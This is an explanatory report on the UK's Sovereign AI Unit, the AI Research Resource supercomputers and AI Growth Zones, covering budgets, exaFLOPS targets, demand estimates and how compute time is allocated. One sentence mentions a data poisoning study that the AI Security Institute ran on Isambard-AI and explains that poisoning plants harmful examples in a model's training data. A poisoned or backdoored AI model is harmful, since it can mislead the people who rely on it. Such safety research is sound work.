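# The UK Sovereign AI Unit and the national compute strategy: the AI Research Resource and AI Growth Zones

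## What the strategy consists of and where the Sovereign AI Unit fits

The Sovereign AI Unit, which now calls itself Sovereign AI, is a British government body that works as a venture fund. It uses public money to buy shares in AI startups, most of which will never be worth much, in the hope that a few become very large. It also gives some startups free time on the country's public supercomputers. The fund has £500 million and usually invests between £1 million and £10 million at a time, according to its website, *Backing British AI Startups*.

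The Sovereign AI Unit is one part of a wider plan for computing power. The supercomputers are part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a publicly funded service that is free to approved users. Most of the country's new capacity should come from AI Growth Zones, sites where the government helps with power and planning so that private companies will build large AI data centres.

Compute is processing power for AI, supplied by chips in data centres. Training means building a model from data, which occupies many chips at once for a long time. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time someone uses it. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the chip on which most AI models run. The Sovereign AI Unit offers up to a million GPU hours to a start-up, enough to run roughly 114 chips day and night for a year, or a thousand chips for six weeks.

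The Sovereign AI Unit is a venture fund that can also give companies time on public supercomputers. The UK government explained why in *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, published when it launched the fund on 16 April 2026. It described access to specialist hardware as the binding constraint on the first six companies it chose. A company that wants to train its own model needs a great deal of this hardware before it has much to sell. A private investor can only provide money to rent chips, whereas the state already has the machines and can also decide visas within a working day and help companies get access to data. In return for the compute, some of the companies gave the unit a right of first refusal on a future investment.

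This argument is decent for companies that train models but weaker for those whose main cost is staff or sales. It also does not show whether a start-up would use a GPU hour better than the university team that would otherwise have had it.

### From the action plan to the fund

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed all three parts of the scheme. That month, ministers told the UK Parliament that they would create AI Growth Zones and expand the country's "sovereign" compute at least twentyfold by 2030. In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan government response*, they also promised a long-term compute strategy for spring 2025. The government published the strategy on 17 July and called it a roadmap.

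The money came from the Spending Review of June 2025, and two £2 billion figures are easy to confuse. Mind the Product's *UK Government earmarks £2 billion for AI Action Plan* (2025) covered a £2 billion package for AI in general, including its use in public services. A month later, the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) committed "up to £2 billion" to public compute alone. Over £1 billion of that is for the AI Research Resource and up to £750 million is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which leaves at most about £250 million for everything else. The Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million is too large to come from that remainder and is a separate sum. DSIT also traced it to the Spending Review and in one place described it as "up to" £500 million, in partnership with the British Business Bank, the state-owned development bank.

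The UK government announced on the day of the roadmap that it had set up the unit inside DSIT. At first the unit acted more like a research funder than an investor. It put £8 million into OpenBind, a consortium building an open dataset for drug discovery, and supported a £5 million fellowship for AI researchers in science. It became more like a venture fund later, when James Wise of the venture firm Balderton Capital became chair, and then at its April 2026 launch, when it bought its first stake in a company, Callosum, which writes software to make different kinds of chip work together.

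The unit has since started running a procurement scheme in which public bodies act as early customers for British AI companies. The government opened the first contests on 31 August 2026. The scheme was worth £100 million, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). By 2 December it was worth £180 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), which announced the first two contracts, worth £5.1 million together. One of the winners, Doubleword, makes inference cheaper and was also among the six companies that received AIRR time in April. The state can therefore supply a company with compute, take an option on its shares and buy its product through one unit. This helps small firms, but it also means that the unit's judgement of a company gets fewer independent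 checks than if separate bodies made those decisions.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the latest addition to the fund, £60 million for direct investment, on 24 October, four days before the Budget. If the original £500 million stands, the fund now totals £560 million. The increase was a modest part of the Budget's AI spending, which Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put at more than £700 million. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for risks, received twice as much new money as the fund.

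These sums do not give a clear budget for the unit. At the April launch, for instance, ministers spoke of a £500 million effort and a £282 million offer for research and development, but did not explain how far the two overlap. The phrase "£500 million fund" probably does not mean that £500 million is available for buying shares.

### The roadmap's four aims and the actions that affect the unit

DSIT arranged the roadmap as ten actions under four aims:

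- build a modern public compute system, through the AIRR, the Edinburgh machine and a network of supercomputing centres (actions 1 to 3);
- put that compute to use, by steering it towards national priorities (actions 4 and 5);
- build AI infrastructure on a much larger scale, through AI Growth Zones and new energy supplies for them (actions 6 to 8);
- create "sovereign, secure and sustainable capability", which in practice means backing British suppliers of computing technology (actions 9 and 10).

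Action 5 guarantees both the unit and AISI dedicated access to the AIRR supercomputers and lets each allocate its share according to its needs. Companies that the unit backs therefore don't have to compete in the ordinary application rounds run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder. DSIT did not specify the size of either share in the roadmap, and techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the document but wanted more detail on this point.

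Action 6 commits the government to AI Growth Zones, where the strategy's reliance on private investment is clearest. DSIT expected public machines to provide only a small share of the country's compute. It counted £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over the previous twelve months, compared with its own £2 billion over the years to 2030. The unit has no formal role in the zones, but they matter to it because a start-up that outgrows its free allocation will have to buy compute somewhere, and because the zones are supposed to become a market for the British hardware companies the unit invests in.

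Action 9 concerns that market. British designers of new chips would first test their products on the AIRR and in the supercomputing centres, then sell the successful ones at scale to data centres in the zones. DSIT's ideal was a zone running entirely on British-designed technology, from chip to software. In June 2026, the UK government announced larger sums for the idea in *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

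Action 10 makes compute a priority for the unit's own investments, and the unit seems to have acted on this. Compute is listed first among the five priority sectors on its website, Callosum fits that priority, and in November 2026 the unit joined the British Business Bank in backing the chip designer Fractile. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) put that funding round at more than £500 million, about as much as the unit's entire original budget. An investment at the fund's usual ceiling of £10 million would have been less than 2 per cent of the round. The unit's money can hardly be decisive for companies of that size, so any influence it has must come from the other things it offers.

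The arrangement in outline:

| Part | Who pays | Who owns the machines | Who decides on access | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource | Taxpayers | The public sector; universities in Bristol and Cambridge host the first two | UKRI for most routes; the unit and AISI for their own shares | Approved researchers, public bodies and companies, free of charge |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Taxpayers | It has none and draws on the AIRR | The unit | Companies and projects that it backs |
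| AI Growth Zones | Mostly private investors | Mostly private companies | The owners, on commercial terms | Paying customers |

### What "sovereign" means here

DSIT defined sovereignty in compute as "the ability to act independently and effectively where it matters most", and it expressly rejected isolation and self-sufficiency as goals. The government wanted the power to direct compute to national priorities, protect sensitive data, and support research and public services on its own terms. In practice, sovereignty depends mostly on location. Capacity from the AIRR and the zones should be located in the UK and serve national goals, so that the country does not simply rent compute from abroad.

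This test is broad. Isambard-AI, the AIRR's machine in Bristol, and Dawn, in Cambridge, both pass it, although they run on chips from the American companies Nvidia and Intel respectively. A data centre in a growth zone could have an American owner, American chips and mostly American customers and still pass if ministers thought it served the country's goals. DSIT listed partnerships with Anthropic, an American AI company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, among the unit's early achievements, on the grounds that they gave Britain a "stake" in frontier AI.

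There is a reasonable case for defining sovereignty by where a computer is located rather than where its chips are made. Britain doesn't make chips of this class, so a government that insisted on British hardware would have no supercomputer to offer. During a pandemic, ministers can give urgent work priority on a machine in Bristol, which they could not count on doing with rented capacity in another country.

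But location protects against only some interruptions. If the United States restricted chip exports, the machines already in Bristol and Cambridge would keep running, but replacing or expanding them would become difficult. Access to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers could stop overnight. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (informationmatters, 2026) reported that the European Union's digital chief had cited American export controls on Anthropic's models, imposed in June 2026, as evidence that Europe could lose access to strategic technology. DSIT was not entirely consistent on this point. Elsewhere in the roadmap, it wrote that the zones would ensure the country was "not reliant on overseas providers", which is hard to reconcile with a programme that depends on foreign suppliers and private capital.

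The sharper criticism is that the definition leaves out Britain's dependence on foreign AI systems. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, asks whether the government's approach would let Britain influence the AI systems that shape its future, and answers "not yet". It argues that this dependence was deepening while ministers spent on infrastructure, research and partnerships. A supercomputer in Bristol, for example, does not reduce a hospital's dependence on an American model.

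The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also asked the government to define sovereign AI capability, assess how much of it the country had, and provide a way to track it. In a letter of 18 December 2025, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), replied that it meant having what the UK needs "to become a global leader in AI" and listed programmes and their budgets, but gave no way to measure it. Her wording is also broader than the roadmap's, because almost any spending on British AI would count towards it. Under the roadmap's wording, one can at least ask where a given machine is and who controls it.

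### Who is responsible since July 2026

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT in July 2026, about three years after Rishi Sunak had created it, and divided its work between three departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, is the official account of the changes. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI, and gained a new AI Taskforce. The culture department took over telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service. Science and technology policy joined business and trade in a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

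The fact sheet does not mention the unit, the AIRR or the growth zones. *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, the UK government's official profile of the minister for AI, lists all three among his duties. Narayan holds a joint post in BIST and the Cabinet Office. The three fall under the BIST half of his post, while AISI, AI strategy and the taskforce fall under the Cabinet Office half.

The unit's announcements make it unclear which department is in charge. AIRR guidance from autumn 2026 names BIST as the responsible department, but the Cabinet Office is the lead publisher of the unit's press releases. The Cabinet Office published *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) jointly with BIST on 5 November. On 2 December it announced the first procurement contracts jointly with the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, but not BIST. The most likely explanation is that the minister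 has two departments and therefore two press offices. The list of duties is better evidence of who is in charge than the departments named on the press releases.

The unit and AISI were both in DSIT, which also ran the AIRR. The unit now answers through Narayan to Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, while AISI answers to Louise Haigh at the Cabinet Office but gets its guaranteed compute from the AIRR, which belongs to Reynolds's department. Any dispute between them over chips would therefore be between departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the break-up of DSIT in general terms, saying that the department had only just recovered from its last reorganisation and that another would bring uncertainty and a loss of focus. The compute programme may suffer less, since the unit, the AIRR and the growth zones all moved to the same department.

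## The public supercomputers and the twentyfold expansion

The AIRR that Jonathan Reynolds's department took over in July 2026 consists mostly of one machine, Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor. Some researchers had early access in the first half of 2025, and the full machine opened in July 2025.

The other machines are in Cambridge. Dawn is older and much smaller, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Zenith opened in June 2026 and uses AMD's MI355X chips. DSIT and UKRI jointly paid its £36 million cost. DSIT chose to buy from three chipmakers so that the AIRR would not rely on a single supplier. The drawback for users is that most developers write AI software for Nvidia's chips first, and often have to adapt it before it runs well on other chips.

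Official sources disagree on whether Dawn still belongs to the AIRR. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026, last updated 29 July), a call for organisations to host the next supercomputer, listed Isambard-AI and Dawn as the current machines and Zenith as further capacity. But the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page offers users only Isambard-AI and Zenith. The government did not mention a closure in either place, and Dawn still seems to be running. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, put it 117th in the November 2026 Top500 ranking of the world's supercomputers, although a place there doesn't mean that anyone can apply to use it. Most likely, Zenith has replaced Dawn for new AIRR users, while Dawn carries on with other work and perhaps some older AIRR projects.

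### How many chips make 420 AI exaFLOPS

DSIT aims to raise the AIRR's capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second, but the roadmap doesn't specify which kind of calculation counts, and the choice greatly affects the figure.

Weather and physics simulations usually need 64 bits to store each number, while AI models can use 16, 8 or sometimes 4. Each halving roughly doubles the speed of a chip designed for it. Chipmakers can double the speed they quote again by assuming "sparsity", where two of every four numbers in a model are zero and the chip can skip them. Few developers build their models this way, so few users get this extra speed.

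Nvidia rates the GPU in Isambard-AI at 3,958 trillion calculations per second, using 8-bit numbers and assuming sparsity. The official figure follows directly:

5,448 chips × 3,958 trillion = 21.6 billion billion calculations per second, or 21.6 AI exaFLOPS.

So the 21 exaflops figure is a theoretical peak under generous assumptions. With 16-bit numbers and no sparsity, a more common way to train a model, Isambard-AI's peak is 5.4 exaflops. In the Top500 test, which uses 64-bit numbers, it reached about 0.22 exaflops. It ranked eleventh in November 2025 and, as Salmon reported, fifteenth a year later.

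The table applies the different rules to the target, using the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Nvidia rates this chip at about 10,000 trillion 8-bit calculations per second with sparsity, and AMD gives the chip in Zenith almost the same rating.

| Counting rule | Isambard-AI | Blackwell chips needed for 420 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, with sparsity | Its chips have no 4-bit mode | 21,000 |
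| 8-bit, with sparsity | 21.6 | 42,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 10.8 | 84,000 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 5.4 | 168,000 |

The second row is the only one that matches the starting figure of 21. But the roadmap does not stop ministers from counting new machines at 4 bits and the old one at 8, which would halve the number of chips they had to buy. Users who train models with 16-bit numbers would then get far less than twenty times the 2025 capacity, even though the government had met its target.

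Zenith is already an example of this difficulty. DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) promised in January that supercomputing capacity would increase sixfold. This must have meant capacity at Cambridge, since £36 million could not buy another 100 AI exaFLOPS. Intel's 16-bit rating puts Dawn at a little under 1 AI exaFLOPS, so six times Dawn is about 5. If DSIT compared the two machines at 16 bits, Zenith would be rated at about 20 AI exaFLOPS under the rule used for Isambard-AI, but £36 million seems too little for a machine of that size, so about 5 is the safer estimate.

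On that basis, the AIRR had roughly 27 AI exaFLOPS in December 2026, or 6 per cent of the target, if Dawn still counts.

### The money and what it has bought

DSIT planned to spend about £250 million on AI computing from 2025 and about £750 million from 2027, with investment expected to exceed £300 million in 2029. The first two sums make up the £1 billion for the AIRR. Salmon puts funding for the AIRR's initial stage, mostly Isambard-AI and Dawn, at £250 million. If this is the same £250 million, the new money is closer to £750 million than to £1 billion. DSIT wrote that the full £1 billion was "to expand" the AIRR, which suggests that the two £250 million sums are separate, but the roadmap has no breakdown that would confirm this.

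The government planned to add capacity in three ways. Purpose-built supercomputers would remain the core, because training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips. Rented cloud computing would handle sudden peaks in demand and much of the inference. Private companies might design, build and possibly operate some machines in partnership with the government.

Only the first of these has produced any capacity so far. DSIT meant to launch a procurement competition for cloud computing in 2025, but in July 2026 it still described the AIRR Cloud as a future service. Rented capacity can arrive quickly, and its owner bears the loss when the chips become outdated, but access ends with the contract. DSIT did not explain in the roadmap how capacity that may change from month to month would count towards the 420.

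The main purchase is a £750 million supercomputer that will mix several types of chip, which the prime minister announced at London Tech Week in June 2026. Its budget is the same size as the whole sum that the roadmap set aside for AIRR expansion from 2027. DSIT divided it into three parts:

- £150 million for new kinds of inference chip, through an advance market commitment, in which the government agrees to buy a product early so that the maker can afford to develop it;
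- £250 million for more specialised hardware later;
- £350 million for conventional AI chips, the data centre and its infrastructure.

There may be extra money for running costs and a possible quantum computer. The first phase should open in early 2028 and use up to 10 megawatts of power. The full system should follow in the financial year 2029/30 and use 20 to 30 megawatts.

More than half of the budget is for specialised hardware, mostly for running models (inference). This is a reasonable forecast of demand, since DSIT expects inference to make up most of the country's AI computing, and AI agents use a great deal of it. It is less helpful to start-ups that want to train a model from scratch, which are the companies that the unit's offer of free compute suits best. They will depend mainly on the conventional chips, and the £350 million for those chips also has to cover the building.

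DSIT asked possible hosts to come forward by 10 August 2026. The lead host must be a British research organisation with experience of running national computing services, so a private data-centre company can join a bid but not lead it. DSIT would control access to the machine. The exercise did not commit the government to anything, and shortlisted organisations would still have to go through a formal selection. As of early December the government had not announced a host. Early 2028 is therefore a demanding date, although the consultants London Economics judged how quickly the first two machines were set up "remarkable" by government standards.

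Work on the chips is further along than work on the building. DSIT had expected to award the advance market commitment in the summer, but ministers announced it on 6 December, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million, nearly all of the £150 million available. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) announced £9.8 million for the AIRR Foundry at Durham University, a specialist supercomputer on which British chip firms can demonstrate their products.

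| Capacity | Position in early December 2026 | AI exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Running | 21 |
| Dawn | Apparently running, but no longer on the official list | Under 1 |
| Zenith | Running | About 5 (estimate) |
| Inference hardware from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai | Contracted | No figure published |
| Rest of the £750 million supercomputer | Planned, with no host announced | No figure published |
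| AIRR Cloud | Planned | No figure published |
| AIRR Foundry | Funding announced | No figure published |

Nearly 400 of the 420 AI exaFLOPS therefore have no published source. DSIT gave no speed for the new supercomputer, but it did give power limits, which allow a rough check. To close the gap alone at 30 megawatts, the machine would have to supply about 13 AI exaFLOPS per megawatt. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 130 kilowatts and supplies between 5 and 6 AI exaFLOPS per megawatt with 8-bit numbers and sparsity, before any allowance for cooling. The new machine would therefore need chips more than twice as efficient. Chips bought in 2028 or 2029 may well be that good, and the specialised ones could be better still. Counting at 4 bits instead of 8 would also close most of that efficiency gap without any improvement in the chips.

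In the evidence annex to its compute plans, the UK government estimated that public-sector compute demand could reach 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, twenty times what Isambard-AI and Dawn use together. Those two must therefore use about 10 megawatts. Adding a 30-megawatt machine would quadruple the AIRR's 2025 electricity use, not counting Zenith and the cloud service. The rest of the twentyfold expansion has to come from better chips, lower precision or rented machines. Better chips benefit users, but lower precision helps only those whose work can tolerate it.

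### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The budget of up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer is separate from the £750 million for the AIRR's new machine. UKRI will fund the Edinburgh supercomputer, and the Edinburgh Parallel Computing Centre will run it. Salmon recalls that Labour and its Conservative predecessors argued at length over whether anyone had allocated funding to it.

The Edinburgh machine will replace ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer, and mainly serve scientists who simulate the climate, materials, the flow of air over a wing and the like. These simulations need 64-bit numbers, and AI exaFLOPS are a poor measure of how fast a machine can calculate with them. DSIT expected the system to start in early 2027 and to be powerful enough to have ranked among the world's top five in July 2025. Its chips will also be able to run AI work, but it belongs to a different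 service, and the government should not count it towards the 420 AI exaFLOPS.

Some of this spending replaces old capacity. DSIT warned in the roadmap that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within eighteen months, by about January 2027. University groups that lose their local machines will probably turn to the national ones, so some of the growth in demand for the AIRR will come from researchers who used to compute elsewhere.

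### What the compute is worth and how much the country needs

In November 2026 the government published two studies that bear on whether the expansion is worth its cost and large enough. The first, which BIST released alongside London Economics's evaluation of the AIRR, covers the returns on all of Britain's public AI computing. Salmon reports a central estimate of £6 in returns for every £1 of public spending.

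This is modest by the standards of such studies. Sim, in *UK's Supercomputer Delivers £8 to Economy for Every £1 Spent*, reported a return of £8.30 per £1 for ARCHER2. That analysis compared £4.2 billion of benefits over five years with costs of £100 million for the machine and £400 million for research funding. Academic research accounted for £3.7 billion of the benefits. Most of the results of academic research are not sold, so economists have to estimate their value, usually from the returns on earlier research. The return also depends on which costs the analysts include. Counting only the £100 million machine would have given £42 per £1.

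The £6 estimate must also be mostly a forecast, because Isambard-AI had been fully open for only sixteen months. It depends on what researchers would have done without the machines, since some would have rented chips or used a university cluster. The figure is an average for the whole programme, and the next £750 million might earn less because the first few thousand chips probably went to projects that had waited a long time for them. The estimate may still be right, and a return well below £6 would still justify the spending, but the estimate is weak evidence for choosing a twentyfold expansion over, for example, a tenfold one.

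In the second study, the consultants Technopolis estimated that British users currently need 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in hours of Nvidia's H100 chip. They forecast that demand will reach 1.1 trillion hours a year by 2031, roughly 28 to 33 times the current level.

The evidence came partly from a survey, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, which asked users what advanced computing they had and what they expected to need. techUK's *Call for input* invited its members to take part. Technopolis acknowledged that the answers probably leaned towards existing users of national facilities. It also examined five years of academic papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to see where interest in AI was growing. Interest grew most in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent. That is a good reason not to design the AIRR only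 for computer scientists, although a historian who mentions AI in a paper may not have used any GPU hours.

The estimate of current demand is hard to believe. Using 33 billion GPU hours in a year would take about 3.8 million H100s running nonstop. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone could draw 2.6 gigawatts, and the rest of the servers and the cooling would bring the total to around 5 gigawatts. Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid* put the capacity of all the UK's data centres at 2.4 gigawatts, and most of them do ordinary business computing.

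Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of the UK's demand for advanced compute. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion GPU hours is about 5 billion, but Isambard-AI, by far the largest AI machine in those programmes, can supply at most 48 million a year, about a hundredth of that. The two findings are consistent only if the 15 per cent measures something other than hours, such as the proportion of users.

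Part of the gap could be real demand that British data centres do not serve. When someone in Leeds uses an American chatbot, the chips may be in Virginia, and a study of British demand could fairly include them. Technopolis may also have counted compute that people want but can't get. A mistake in scaling up from the survey to the whole country is at least as likely. Salmon calls the growth "staggering" but does not explain the starting figure.

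Meeting the 2031 forecast would take about 126 million H100s, which would draw 88 gigawatts at full power, more than double the UK's average electricity consumption. Later chips will do more work per watt, but even if they were five times as efficient, they would need almost 18 gigawatts, not counting cooling, whereas DSIT forecast that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030.

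The growth rate may be more useful than the totals, since a scaling error would affect both ends of the forecast. But it still depends on what current users expect to want, and they have little reason to ask for less of a free service. If demand grows about thirtyfold by 2031, an AIRR twenty times its 2025 size would meet a smaller share of demand than it does now.

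## How public compute is allocated and what the Sovereign AI Unit receives

AIRR time is free and the main machine is nearly full, so the government has to ration access by committee, quota and sometimes lottery. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reported that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90 per cent of capacity and that some applicants have asked for ten times as much time as is available. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre that runs the machine, told Olson that charging a fee would exclude some socially valuable projects, and he is probably right.

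In the roadmap, DSIT criticised older public supercomputing services for trying to keep their machines busy instead of asking what the work achieved. Its principles for the AIRR include "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone with a suitable project may apply, but most capacity should go to ambitious projects with credible plans. DSIT also wanted fast decisions, support for national priorities and the power to redirect the machines in a crisis.

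The government has a good technical reason not to divide all the computing time into small allocations, because nobody could then train the large models that justified building the machine. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists up to 10,000 GPU hours through Gateway, mainly for first-time users, and up to 20,000 through Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized companies. Both routes give users three months. Ten thousand hours over three months is about five GPUs running nonstop, which is enough to test code or adapt a small model but far too little to train a large one.

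DSIT planned a track for general use, a track for mission-driven science, and reserved shares for AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit. The first science call, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), was for large projects in fields such as fusion and medical research. A separate route, Innovator, offered smaller awards for new algorithms and early products. The 2026 open access call covers the subjects of both, so general use and mission-driven science are no longer clearly separate.

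| Route | Open to | GPU hours per project | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code | Up to 10,000 | UKRI |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | UKRI |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Researchers and companies | 50,000 to 150,000 | UKRI |
| AI for Science call (closed December 2025) | Researchers, charities and companies | 200,000 to 1 million | An independent panel advised |
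| Open access call (closed July 2026) | Researchers, public bodies and companies | 50,000 to 1.4 million | UKRI and BIST, after review by other applicants |
| Sovereign AI Unit's share | Start-ups doing AI research in the UK | Up to 1 million | The unit |
| AISI's share | AISI's own work | No published limit | AISI |

*UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) mentions a data poisoning study that AISI did on Isambard-AI with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. AISI's share of Isambard-AI's time is hard to work out. Olson attributed about three-quarters of the machine's time to academic research and a quarter to companies, which leaves nothing for AISI, so those figures must either be very rounded or include AISI's work under research.

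### An application to the open access call

A small company that wants 200,000 GPU hours to train a model for designing battery materials can apply to the UK government's *AI open access call* or to the Sovereign AI Unit, but not to both. The call offers up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, enough for 160 of the smallest projects or five of the largest. Applications to the call close on 17 July 2026. Projects can start as early as 24 August and run for 6 or 12 months.

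The company gets no money, and because free compute counts as a subsidy, it must pay part of the project's cost itself. For a small company, the compute can make up at most 70 per cent of the cost of feasibility studies and industrial research, and 45 per cent of the cost of experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. The limits for medium-sized companies are 60 and 35 per cent. If the compute were worth £450,000, our small company would need to spend about £193,000 of its own on industrial research, or £550,000 on experimental development. University teams are exempt from this requirement.

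The proposal must fit one of the government's priority fields, be ambitious or impossible without the AIRR, and address any ethical problems. The company must have used GPUs before and show that it now needs more, so in practice newcomers go to Gateway first.

Applicants review one another's proposals. Each scores up to five, and UKRI automatically rejects the application of any reviewer who misses the deadline. Because applicants might mark down their rivals, UKRI divides them into pools, each with its own budget, and assigns proposals so that a reviewer's scores cannot affect the ranking of the reviewer's own application. A start-up may still not want to show its plans to strangers in the same field, which could be a reason to choose the Sovereign AI Unit instead.

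UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets compute first, with some random selection if there isn't enough for everyone. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, also with some random selection, until the budget runs out. Only proposals above a quality threshold can enter the draw, and UKRI and BIST make the final decision. A few reviewers can't reliably separate two proposals of similar quality, and a draw between them doesn't favour the better-known university.

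UKRI sets quotas for successful applicants to spread their work over the life of a project. The government can also pause their access to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs, but it promises as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling.

### The unit's own route

The unit began with a pilot call, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), published on 30 June. Only universities and public research organisations could apply, and they had one week to propose short projects in fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, or defence and national security. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. The unit's early awards included support for MACE, a materials model from the University of Cambridge, according to TechRound's *UK Government Launch Sovereign AI Unit*.

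In March 2026 the unit opened its share to start-ups and university spinouts. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued this access at around £20 million a year. Small companies could already use the machines, although the article described them as previously reserved for frontier research. Those companies could get no more than 150,000 GPU hours unless their work fitted one of the priority sciences, whereas the unit offered up to a million.

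The UK government named the first six start-ups to receive compute in April:

- Prima Mente builds models of human biology to study brain diseases such as Alzheimer's.
- Cosine trains coding models for defence and regulated industries.
- Cursive, founded by former DeepMind staff, develops AI agents that keep learning as people use them.
- Doubleword makes inference cheaper.
- Twig Bio is building a model for designing microbes that manufacture ingredients.
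- Odyssey develops "world models", which learn from sights and sounds as well as words.

The unit judged applicants on strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to scale and material need for compute. Most of the six train their own models, so their need is plausible. Doubleword's need is less obvious, since its business is helping customers run models. Applicants also have to do substantial AI research in the UK but can have operations elsewhere, as Odyssey does in California.

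Some of the six companies gave the unit a right of first refusal, which normally means that a company must offer it the chance to invest before accepting someone else's money. The right isn't a shareholding, and it earns nothing unless the unit later buys shares and they rise in value. The government therefore overstated its effect when it said that this would ensure "the public captures value" from the compute. It didn't say which companies had agreed to the right or on what terms.

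The right also gives the unit a mixed motive. It is supposed to give compute to strategically important companies, but it may later want to buy shares in the companies it supports. Strategically important companies will often be good investments too, but when they aren't, a venture fund will tend to prefer a company that could become very large over one that is only useful.

In June the unit doubled the compute available to start-ups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours in total. That month Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre, named Ineffable Intelligence as another early recipient of the fund's support but did not say how much compute it had. In November, the Cabinet Office announced compute and investment for Potential Sciences, which uses quantum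 chemistry to help design medicines. The company's founder said its code was 100 times more efficient, so an early funding round could pay for work that had once needed a dedicated data centre. This claim makes the company's need for public compute harder to judge.

The round had closed by September. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* page still listed a limit of one million GPU hours per company that month, but by late November it no longer listed one.

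### How many companies the share can serve

Reports in March put the unit's original share at 10 per cent of the AIRR's capacity. The government's April announcement gives no percentage, and neither do the unit's articles about its compute offer, so the 10 per cent is best treated as an assumption. The awards run on Isambard-AI, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, which makes the calculation simple:

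5,448 chips × 8,760 hours in a year = 47.7 million GPU hours.

A tenth of the machine's GPU hours is about 4.8 million, which would be worth £20 million at about £4.20 an hour. At £2 an hour, £20 million would buy 10 million hours, about a fifth of the machine's total. The reported value therefore can't confirm the reported share without the hourly price used to calculate it.

The average request was at most about 335,000 GPU hours (67 million divided by 200). The table shows how many requests of that size the share would cover before and after the doubling.

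| Unit's share of Isambard-AI | GPU hours a year | Awards of 1 million hours | Awards of the average size requested | Hours requested for each hour available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 4.8 million | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 per cent | 9.5 million | 9 | 28 | 7 |

These figures make no allowance for maintenance or faults, and they exclude Dawn and Zenith. They also treat every request as covering a single year, although some companies may have wanted to spread their hours over a longer period. Even so, 67 million GPU hours would occupy the whole of Isambard-AI for about seventeen months. Companies probably need less than they requested, since the time is free, but the unit would still have to turn most applicants away.

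If each of the first six awards had been the maximum of a million hours, they would have totalled 6 million, more than a tenth of what the machine could supply in a year. So some companies received less than the maximum, or they had more than a year to use their hours, or the share was larger than 10 per cent. The government could settle this by publishing the size of each award.

If the unit now has a fifth of Isambard-AI's time, it has about 9.5 million GPU hours a year, more than the 8 million hours in the open access call. It would also control about four-fifths of the time companies receive, which Olson estimates at a quarter of the machine's total, or about 12 million GPU hours a year. For a British company that wants public compute, the unit's opinion probably matters more than UKRI's.

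### What London Economics found

London Economics's baseline evaluation covers the AIRR's set-up and early operation, giving later studies a point of comparison. It draws partly on a survey of users. According to Salmon, universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 universities, an average of nearly ten each. The AIRR therefore served a wide range of researchers in its early phase, despite the roadmap's references to big bets.

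The vast majority of AIRR users said its benefits outweighed the time and resources they had spent getting access. About two-fifths said it had led to new innovations, products or services. London Economics also found that the people running the machines had become more skilled and that universities and industry had formed more partnerships.

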